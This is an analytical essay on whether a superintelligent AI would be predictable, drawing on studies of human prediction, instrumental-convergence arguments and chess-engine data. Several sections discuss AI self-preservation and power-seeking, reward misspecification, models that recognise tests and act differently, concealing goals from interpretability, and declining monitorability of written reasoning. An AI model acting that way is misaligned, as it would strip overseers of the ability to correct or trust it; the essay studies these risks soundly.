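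The map is a reason not to assume that an AI will be like us, but it does not show how different any actual AI will be. It covers all possible minds, and engineers will not choose among them at random. They may well choose designs or training data that produce something closer to human minds, as training on human writing might. Bostrom notes that small visible differences between brains can have profound effects on how they function. If so, similar brains do not guarantee similar behaviour, and the similarity between Arendt's and Hill's brains tells us little about how well either could have predicted the other.

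The argument also applies only to prediction by simulation. People routinely predict animals whose minds differ a good deal from theirs. A shepherd knows which way the flock will run when the dog appears, and probably learned this by watching sheep. So a nonhuman mind may still be predictable to someone who has been able to study it.

### Predicting minds that are not human

People may go on simulating even when they know it is inappropriate. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 study by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. They then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. When retelling the stories or answering questions about them, they tended to describe God as in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp,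 a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also treated Uncomp as human-like, though significantly less than the first group treated God.

This experiment measures a habit of thought. Predictions about God and Uncomp couldn't be checked against their actual behavior, so the study gives no error rate for any of the four kinds of prediction. But it does suggest that telling people an AI is not human won't be enough to stop them from imagining it as human.

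Early biologists made a similar mistake when they tried to predict the effects of natural selection by imagining what they would do in its place. According to Yudkowsky, the result was a great deal of nonsense. From the late 1960s, researchers began replacing these guesses with more careful theory, and they became better at predicting evolution even though it is unlike a human mind.

A theory about machines can be wrong too. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "mechanomorphism" to mean the assumption that an AI will behave like a stereotypical machine. Its main example is Kasparov, who in 1989 called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous. In February 1996, in the first game of his first match against Deep Blue, the program gave up a pawn without any forced way of winning it back. Kasparov, who had believed that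 computers could not judge the long-term effects of such a move, was stunned and lost the game.

He then revised his theory. He had noticed that the program drifted when it had no concrete target to calculate towards, so he avoided giving it one for the rest of the match. He won, and wrote afterwards that he could work out the program's priorities and adjust his play, while it could not do the same to him. He lost to a later version of the program in 1997.

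Kasparov's experience is evidence both for and against step 2. Within a few games, he learned enough about a very unhuman opponent to exploit its weaknesses, so people can predict minds they cannot simulate. But his theory described one version of the program, and it did not keep him from losing to the next. He was also one of the best chess players alive, and most people who try to predict a superintelligence will be much further behind it than he was behind the program.

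### How accurately people's behaviour can be predicted

We still need a baseline for the comparison, which is how well people predict each other. Laboratory games provide some of the evidence. In the task used in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior*, participants see two players who can each share their coins or keep them. Participants predict what one player will do, rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and then learn what the player chose. This is action prediction with only two options. As the title indicates, the adolescents did it partly by predicting goals, working out what motivated a player and using this to predict the player's behaviour more generally.

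In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model they had trained to behave like a human participant, on a task from an earlier study. In that study, people predicted the choices of either human players or an artificial agent in four economic games. The agent's choices matched the human players' in overall statistics but followed a different pattern. Centaur predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial agent with only 35%, which Binz and colleagues say mirrors the results for people.

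This evidence comes closest to testing step 2, because the same predictors answered the same questions about people and a machine. If each game had two options, as the coin task did, random guessing would score 50%, and a score of 35% would mean that expecting human behaviour was worse than guessing. The artificial agent was strange but not especially clever, so the result supports the claim about unfamiliar minds but has no bearing on the claim about superior ones. It also does not show how well people would predict such an agent after studying it for months.

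Machines can sometimes predict people better than other people can. In *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, Fitch and Kvam (2026) trained neural networks to infer human players' intentions from their movements in a continuous control task. The most useful inputs came from a mathematical model of how people approach or avoid things. With these inputs, the networks identified players' intentions more accurately than human observers did. This is a form of goal prediction, though a player's intention in a short game is very different from a final goal. The result suggests that simulating a similar mind is not always the most accurate way to predict it, even when the other mind is human.

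Centaur gives a broader measure of how predictable human choices are. Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the records of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. For each experiment, they trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The model predicted each choice after seeing what the participant had already done.

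They scored the predictions by average negative log-likelihood, which is average surprise in a different unit. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits:

| Predictor | Reported score | Surprise per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.63 bits |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 0.81 bits |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 0.84 bits |

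Guessing evenly between two options would give a surprise of 1 bit. Centaur predicted choices much better than the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks, beating them in all but one experiment, but a good deal of uncertainty remains about what a person in a laboratory will choose next. Centaur's surprise also varied widely between experiments. It was about 2.4 bits on logical reasoning problems, which Binz and colleagues had left out of the training data. Some experiments offer more options than others, so these figures do not show that people are less predictable when they reason than when they gamble.

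These scores measure action prediction, but Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur reproduces the statistics of human behaviour. They let it play through whole experiments using its own earlier choices, and compared the results with those of human participants. In a task where players repeatedly choose between two sources of reward, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In another task, it reproduced both the average and the range of strategies in the human population.

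Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but dispute what this means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism. Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether the match with human behaviour is a sign that the model shares something with human cognition, as Binz and colleagues take it to be.

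This criticism seems fair, and it weakens the claim that predicting a mind requires a mind of the same design. If a program can predict people from records of their behaviour without thinking as they do, a similar program might predict an alien AI, though it would need plenty of examples of the AI's behaviour in relevant situations. Centaur's poor score on the artificial agent doesn't contradict this, because nobody had trained it on that agent.

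### Why life outcomes are harder

The choices in these experiments are small, and the model sees each person's previous ones. Predicting what will happen to someone over several years is much harder. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge to find out how much harder, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected up to the child's ninth birthday. Teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

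Salganik and colleagues compared each team's squared errors with those of someone who simply predicted the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (team's squared error ÷ squared error from predicting the average)

On the R² scale, a perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% (1 − √0.8), and a score of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables, three of which described the mother when the child was born.

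Better techniques would probably not have helped much. The teams used a variety of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best were to the truth, and they tended to fail on the same families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why, in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). Lundberg told the magazine Nautilus that some of the error comes from events that could not have been predicted from the data, such as the death of a parent, and some from the difficulty of learning complicated patterns from limited examples. The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that such unpredictability should be expected in many similar tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

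The Challenge measured how well outcomes such as eviction could be predicted. No family aims for eviction, and it depends partly on the landlord, whereas the airport passenger could predict the destination because the driver was steering towards it. The poor scores therefore do not show that people fail to predict the results of competent, purposeful action. The scores also come from statistical models, and a relative who knew the family might have done better or worse.

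### Why people trust their colleagues

People can be certain that a colleague won't poison the office coffee without knowing whether the colleague will still be married in five years. The Challenge helps explain this difference. For its three yes-or-no outcomes (eviction, a parent's layoff and job training), the errors were small for families where the event didn't happen and large for families where it did. Predicting that a rare event won't happen is nearly always right, and takes no insight into the individual.

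Suppose one colleague in 10,000 commits a monstrous act in a given year. An observer who gives every colleague a 0.01% chance is well calibrated, and the average surprise is only about 0.0015 bits per colleague. By this measure people are extremely predictable, even though the observer has no idea which colleague will commit the act. When one does, the surprise is 13.3 bits. Everyday confidence that a colleague is harmless may come mostly from applying the statistics of people's behaviour to one person.

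People extend this confidence to new colleagues. They can do so because a newcomer is the same kind of creature as other people and grew up in a similar society, so other people's track record is a reasonable guide. Shared design matters here mainly because it helps us choose which track record to use. It doesn't rule out terrible behaviour, since people with ordinary human brains have taken part in massacres. How people behave in peaceful offices may therefore be a bad guide to how they would behave in a war.

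Other predictions about people rely on their limited power. Predicting that a colleague will not hit anyone depends on knowing what she is like. But one could be confident that she will not kill a million people even if she wanted to, because she has no means of doing it and other people would stop her. Yudkowsky remarks that few people would press a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. He may be right, but hardly anyone has ever had that choice, and the record of dictators, who have had more power than most, is much less reassuring than that of ordinary people.

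A superintelligence would probably lack this last safeguard, because it would be better than people at the planning and persuasion they use to restrain one another. Its developers could limit its access, but those limits would have to hold against an agent more capable than the developers. It would also begin without a track record of its own. Developers could build one through testing, but a record from when the system had little power would not show what it does once it has a great deal. Kasparov's experience suggests that an earlier version's record may also mislead. Shared design is the least certain of the three, because a superintelligence would not have a human brain but might have acquired some human dispositions in training.

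Greater power also makes a rare failure matter more. If the chance of a monstrous act is 0.01% a year, the chance of at least one over a century is about 1%. Employers accept risks of that size from their staff because one person can usually do only limited damage before others step in. The same risk would be far too high for a machine that could irreparably harm everyone.

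## Theoretical reasons to expect superintelligence to be more predictable

Bostrom warns that an AI's motives could be stranger than an alien's, but he denies in the same paper that this makes a superintelligence impossible to predict. His warning rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An observer who knows only that a machine is highly intelligent therefore knows nothing about what it wants. Bostrom suggests that the observer can instead look at what the designers intended, at a human mind that served as the machine's template, or at the means that would serve almost any goal. Two further arguments for predictability are that a better reasoner makes fewer mistakes and that engineers have a kind of access to programs that nobody has to people.

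### What the designers intended

If designers can build a superintelligence that stably pursues the goal they chose, anyone who knows the goal can predict that the machine will pursue it. Bostrom points out that people could make this prediction before the machine exists, if they know who will build it and what the builders will want. Greater intelligence makes the outcome easier to predict, because a more intelligent machine will find more ways around any obstacle. The prediction doesn't cover the actions the machine will take to reach that outcome.

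The difficulty is giving the machine the intended goal. Developers of current systems mostly do this by rewarding good behaviour in training, and the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes how this can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one program for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They trained another to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In training, collecting keys had also led to opened chests, so an observer who had watched the program only there could easily have thought it had the intended goal.

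Thorstad thinks such examples tell us little about more capable systems, because they come from very simple programs. Language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

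This is good evidence that the model could identify the right answer, but weaker evidence about what a system would do, because a machine with quite different goals could also identify the answer people wanted. Thorstad is also arguing against catastrophe, which takes a very large error in the goal, while a much smaller error can make predictions fail. A machine that gives slightly too much weight to green tea may be harmless, but predictions based on its designers' intentions will be wrong whenever that extra weight changes its decision.

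### What a machine might inherit from people

Bostrom's second suggestion concerns whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for copying a particular person's brain into software in fine detail. The copy might want what the person wanted, and might keep some of those wants after engineers made it superintelligent. People who knew the original could then predict the copy's goals as they predict each other's. Bostrom advises caution, since the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt the inherited values.

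Nobody has emulated a human brain, but Bostrom's idea could extend to language models, which are built from humanity's writing instead of one person's brain. What someone writes next depends on what they want and believe, so a program that predicts human text well must have learned a lot about human motives. Centaur's success at predicting people's choices after extra training supports this, as does the moral understanding that Thorstad finds in language models. If a model has also acquired those motives, a user can predict it fairly well by asking what a decent and knowledgeable person would do.

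But an emulation would copy the mechanisms that produce a person's behaviour, whereas training on text copies only some of that behaviour. A program might write like a kind person without having kind motives, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Critics of Centaur made a similar point about cognition.

It is also unclear whose motives the model would inherit, because its training text includes the words of saints, fraudsters and fictional robots that seek conquest. Developers train the model further to behave like one helpful character, but an observer who relies on that training must again trust the designers' competence.

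The extension seems reasonable for everyday requests, where human writing contains many examples of what people do. It is much less reliable in situations no human writer has faced, which are where a superintelligence would matter most.

### Means that serve almost any goal

Bostrom's remaining suggestion requires no knowledge of the final goal. A convergent instrumental goal is a means, such as acquiring resources, that would serve many different final goals. Bostrom lists five:

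- **Survival.** An agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around.
- **Keeping its final goals.** A future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones.
- **Better thinking.** Improved reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- **Better technology.** It gets more of what the agent wants from the same inputs.
- **Resources.** Matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

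The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom thinks that predictions of this kind become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goal. Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an agent would seek. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use any spare resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

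He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or one that might find that rivals had already taken the resources within reach. He also says that convergent goals don't make an agent's actions easy to predict, since a superintelligence could pursue them in ways that would never occur to us.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument needs an exact account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Philosophers have based such accounts on probability or on fit, and Sharadin argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

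A simpler objection is that people often don't pursue things that would help them. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would serve many of his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad also has uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict what an agent will pursue, an observer needs to know what the agent would have to give up and how much it values that, which depends on its other goals.

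Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built formal models to support Omohundro's claim. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a more general theorem about agents that collect rewards by moving between states. Roughly, under most ways of assigning rewards to the states, going to a part of the environment with more options is at least as good as going to a part with fewer. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

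In reply, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments favour going there and staying. It would be odd to conclude that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably value all the sheep-counting about equally, so its choice wouldn't depend on how many states the modeller had divided it into. But then it is hard to see why drawing "off" as one state should matter either.

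### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow tests whether a superintelligence would be likely to pursue the things on Bostrom's list. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows, and gives each complete way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. He treats these numbers as random and makes three assumptions about them. The expected value is the same for every world. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above this expected value as below it. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds does not help us guess how much she likes the rest.

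Sia is perfectly rational. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities she assigns to the worlds the act might bring about, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a superintelligent AI can either go on calculating digits of pi or stop to seize humanity's resources. On Gallow's assumptions, it is equally likely to do either, because every set of desires that favours seizing the resources has an equally likely counterpart that favours calculating digits.

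When Sia has three or more options, some slight biases appear in her choices. If an act could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones tend to average out, so its expected utility is usually middling. An act with a nearly certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and so is more likely to be her best option. With an extra assumption about the shape of the distribution, Gallow proves that Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. In his example, her three options have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Knowing these odds, rather than treating the options as equally likely, reduces uncertainty about her choice from 1.585 bits to 1.576, a difference of less than a hundredth of a bit.

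Larger biases can appear over a series of choices. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her take *a*. She is choosing among three worlds: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

She also tends to keep her choices open. If she can take one prize now or wait and choose from nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits nine times in ten. But this tendency doesn't always favour survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play.

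Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He adds that one choice can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither answer is likely.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. It argues that rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning a goal, because once the goal is gone, the agent can't be failing to take the means to a goal it has. That may be right, but a forecaster wants to know what Sia would choose, and in Gallow's model she chooses whether to abandon a goal using the desires she has at the time.

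### Replies to Gallow

Gallow's most doubtful assumption is that how much an agent likes one world is unrelated to how much it likes another. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably like one with a million and one. For many goals, more of something is better, and extra energy and material will usually help achieve them. Sia's desire for each possible history of the universe is instead set separately and at random, so there is no particular thing she wants more of that extra material could help produce.

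Gallow has told critics of his probabilities that he picked the most natural distribution he could think of, and has fairly asked which one they would use instead. Critics who assume that goals have a simple structure are claiming to know something about the agent's goals, so they need evidence that training produces goals of that kind. When one critic complained that his models included no actions like those on Bostrom's list, Gallow replied that he had set out to prove things about every model, not one in particular.

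In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence claim. He defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position confers more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it never loses by doing so and sometimes gains. If the range of lotteries expands in every direction, as it might with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, even at some small risk.

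Tarsney and Gallow reach different answers partly because they make different assumptions about what agents care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and two different acts can lead to the same outcome. Gallow's agents may also care about how they act, so no two acts lead to the same world, and no act can offer everything that another does. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would be more like Tarsney's agents, while one that had learned to value honesty or obedience would be more like Gallow's and might turn down power because of what it would have to do to get it.

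Tarsney also proves that comparing options by how much power they give an agent often doesn't predict which one it will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A "veto" lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, which is certain to prevent it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/9 under the veto. Predicting which option a random agent is more likely to choose requires knowing more about the sort of goals agents tend to have.

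The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Tarsney thinks this chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to try. When many strong rivals hold each other in check, as people do now, the usefulness of power may predict little about their behaviour. So the assumption that an agent seeks power may predict the behaviour of a superintelligence without serious rivals better than that of a person.

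### Predicting danger does not remove it

If Bostrom is right about convergent goals, a superintelligent machine could be predictably dangerous. He expects that in many situations a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself, which could include people. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, but it would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying them. Foreseeing this would not by itself make people safer, just as an amateur who is sure of losing to Deep Blue still loses. The prediction helps only if people act on it while they can still decide what to build.

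If Gallow's objection is right, people have less reason to expect a catastrophe, but they also have less idea of what a superintelligent agent will do. A 50/50 forecast is the least informative answer to a yes-or-no question, yet Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

The forecast also leaves open how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad notes that most people want some money, few would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which may seek power without trying to obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of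 them could choose the toppings, so each gains complete power over the order without anyone losing any. People and an AI with different goals probably couldn't all hold power in this way.

### Fewer mistakes to predict

Another argument for predictability comes from the economist's idea of a rational agent. Suppose two shops sell the same printer, one for £100 and the other for £120, and one shopper in five pays the higher price through habit or inattention. An observer who knows this still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about where the next shopper will go. If shoppers never made this mistake, the observer would have no uncertainty. Bostrom remarks that intelligent agents are better at recognising what serves their goals, so a superintelligence should make fewer mistakes than a person, leaving fewer for an observer to predict.

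This works for the printer because the observer can see which price is lower, whereas a club player often can't see Deep Blue's best move. The observer also has to know what the agent wants, since a shopper might pay £120 to support a friend's business. Gallow proves that if an agent can care about how it acts as well as what results, each of its options would be the best one under infinitely many sets of desires. Knowing that an agent is rational therefore rules out very little until the observer also knows something about its goals.

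Being unpredictable is sometimes rational. In rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, the best strategy is to choose each throw at random with equal probability, which leaves the opponent with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about each throw. Beginners fall into patterns that a good player can exploit. A superintelligence in conflict with people would have the same reason to hide its next move, and would probably hide it better than people hide theirs.

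It is also uncertain how rational a superintelligence would become. Some writers argue that training or competition will remove inconsistent beliefs, because they lead to sure losses. For example, if someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain, a bookmaker could sell them one ticket for 60p that pays £1 if it rains and another for 60p that pays £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and be certain to get back only £1. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. Bostrom notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them. Researchers can also study the question empirically by measuring incoherence in existing models, meaning the share of their errors that varies from run to run.

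The argument is strongest for questions people can answer themselves, such as the date of the next eclipse, on which astronomers agree. But people will mostly want a superintelligence for problems they can't solve.

### Copying, rerunning and testing

The remaining argument is based on developers' access to AI systems. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope call these systems "white boxes" because developers can read and change anything inside them. A parent or employer can influence a person only from the outside. They conclude that AI should in important respects be easier to control than people are.

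Developers can measure how often a program takes each action by rerunning it from exactly the same state. For example, they can ask a language model the same question 1,000 times from that state. If it gives a certain answer in 100 of the runs, the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. They can then change one word of the question and run it another 1,000 times to see what difference the word makes. Psychologists can't do this with a person, because the person remembers the earlier trials.

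Running many tests also lets researchers estimate an upper limit on how often rare behaviour occurs. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A million tests without a failure would give a limit of three in a million. That is low by the standards of human track records, but a system handling 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 300 times daily within that limit.

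The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently during tests, which would make the sample unfair. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine is an extreme case, because it could pass any number of tests while it depended on people. Developers could simulate a situation in which it no longer depended on them, but the machine might see through the simulation. Copying and testing a system therefore let developers predict its ordinary behaviour much better than anyone can predict a person's, but they are much less help in predicting what it would do in the situation developers fear most, when it no longer depends on people.

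### Looking inside

Interpretability research, which examines a program's internals, could help here because it might reveal a goal that the machine has not yet had a chance to act on. The numbers that make up a language model are easy to read but hard to understand, because there are billions of them and nobody wrote them to be understood.

Researchers have made some progress in using a model's internal workings to learn what it will write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. They found that the model had a representation of the word "rabbit", its planned rhyme, before it began the second line. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter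 of the prompts they tried, and a planned rhyme is very different from a hidden final goal. Thorstad accepts that even current systems remain difficult to interpret, and that a system with bad goals might have reason to conceal them.

A superintelligence might find it harder to hide its plans from interpretability research than from ordinary testing, because it may control what it says without controlling every trace its plans leave inside it. The harder problem is that researchers can recognise only what they have concepts for. They might find the part of the program that held a superintelligence's plan and understand it no better than people in the 11th century would have understood a sketch of an air conditioner.

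Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than their internal numbers. If the reasoning includes a plan to delete a file, a person reading it can stop the model before it does so. However, the written reasoning need not match the process that produces the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the total and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

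A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete, as long as plans that matter usually show up in it. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become less monitorable. A decline in one model does not establish a trend, but it shows that developers cannot count on keeping this advantage as their systems improve.

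## Evidence from chess and Go programs

Greater skill could make an agent harder to predict, because it finds more options that observers miss, or easier to predict, because it makes fewer mistakes. Chess and Go are the best places to find out which effect is larger, because programs have long been far better than people at both games.

### The result becomes easier to predict

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player scores better than expected and fall when a player scores worse. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, put masters at 2200 or above, grandmasters typically above 2500 and recent world champions at around 2800. The expected score in a game depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If the stronger player is *D* points ahead, that player's expected score is

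expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players can each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. If there were no draws, these would be the stronger player's chances of winning. An observer's uncertainty about the result would then fall from 1 bit for equal players to 0.44 bits at 400 points and 0.08 bits at 800.

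Ratings predict results partly by definition, because an 800-point gap means that the stronger player is expected to score 99%. They are informative because a player's results against some opponents predict the results against others. Someone who knows no chess can therefore use ratings to forecast a game between two players who have never met.

The forecast depends on accurate ratings. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of lecture notes, supports a correction for official ratings below 2000, which had become inaccurate by the end of 2019. The correction raises a rating of 1200 to 1520 and leaves a rating of 2000 unchanged. The gap between two players with those ratings shrinks from 800 points to 480, and the stronger player's expected score falls from 0.99 to 0.94.

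A new agent has no reliable rating. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to Google's account of the match, reproduced by History of Information, AlphaGo won four of them "to everyone's surprise, including ours". People knew the program was trying to win, but not how good it was. They might misjudge a new superintelligence's chances of success for the same reason.

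### Stronger players' moves match an engine's more often

Regan and Haworth also measured individual moves. They took tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings and used Rybka 3, a chess engine (a program that plays or analyses chess), to evaluate the options in each position. They left out the first eight turns of every game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. For games from 2006 to 2009, they found:

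| Players' rating | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average loss per move, in scaled pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |

The loss is how much worse the player's move was than the engine's, on a scale that shrinks differences when either side is ahead. Rybka's first choice would predict strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, as the argument from fewer mistakes implies.

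Regan and Haworth's model of a player helps to explain this. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, the model gives it a weight

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and a probability of p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player. A smaller *s* means that the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a larger *c* means that the player avoids bad moves more consistently.

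Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, and one is a scaled pawn worse than the other. With the values fitted to 2700-rated players, the model gives the better move a 93% probability, which leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty. With the values for 1600-rated players, the probability is 82%, which leaves 0.68 bits. If the two moves are equally good, the model gives each 50% at any rating. In this model, greater skill reduces uncertainty about whether a player will make a mistake, but not about which of several equally good moves the player will choose.

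The match rates also give a rough idea of how well people could predict the engine. If a 2700-rated player guessed that Rybka would make the same move she would, she would be right in about 56% of these positions, and a 1600-rated player in about 43%. Both might do better if they had studied how Rybka plays.

Most of the stronger player's misses would probably matter little, since players at her level lost an average of only 0.056 scaled pawns per move. However, Rybka searched only 13 half-moves deep, which probably made it about as strong as these grandmasters, so the figures don't measure how well people predict an engine far better than they are.

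### Predicting people and predicting engines

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested how well stronger chess engines predict human moves. The test used games from the website Lichess between players in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1999, with about 500,000 positions for each band. Lichess ratings differ from official ones.

Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion at the time, chose the same move as the human player in 33% to 41% of positions, depending on the version and the player's rating. The strongest version matched human moves most often, even though it played far better than the people it was predicting. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela matched at most 46% of human moves.

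Maia uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. Each version of Maia trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Maia correctly predicted up to 52.9% of human moves, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead, as strong engines do, made its predictions worse. So a program can be far better than people at chess without being especially good at predicting their moves.

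Maia's errors also show where people are hardest to predict. It predicted good moves better than blunders, and did better in positions with only one good move. In a separate test, a network predicted whether a player's next move would be a blunder, and was right 71.7% of the time on a set in which half the moves were blunders. Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that many people had faced, a similar network predicted whether more than 10% of those people had blundered, and was right 76.9% of the time.

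McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often the programs agreed with each other in the same positions. This makes it possible to treat Maia as the predictor and compare people with engines. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 gave these results:

| Player or program that Maia is predicting | Same move as Maia |
|---|---|
| People rated 1900 to 1999 | 52.9% |
| Leela, early in training | 28% |
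| Leela, partly trained | 45% |
| Leela, strongest version | 63% |
| Stockfish, looking 1 half-move ahead | 46% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead | 46% |

Compared with its predictions of people's moves, Maia was more accurate for the strongest Leela and less accurate for the strongest Stockfish. Leela became easier to predict as it improved, because its early versions played almost at random. Stockfish was about equally predictable at its weakest and its strongest. Even the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 57% of positions. These results count against Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence.

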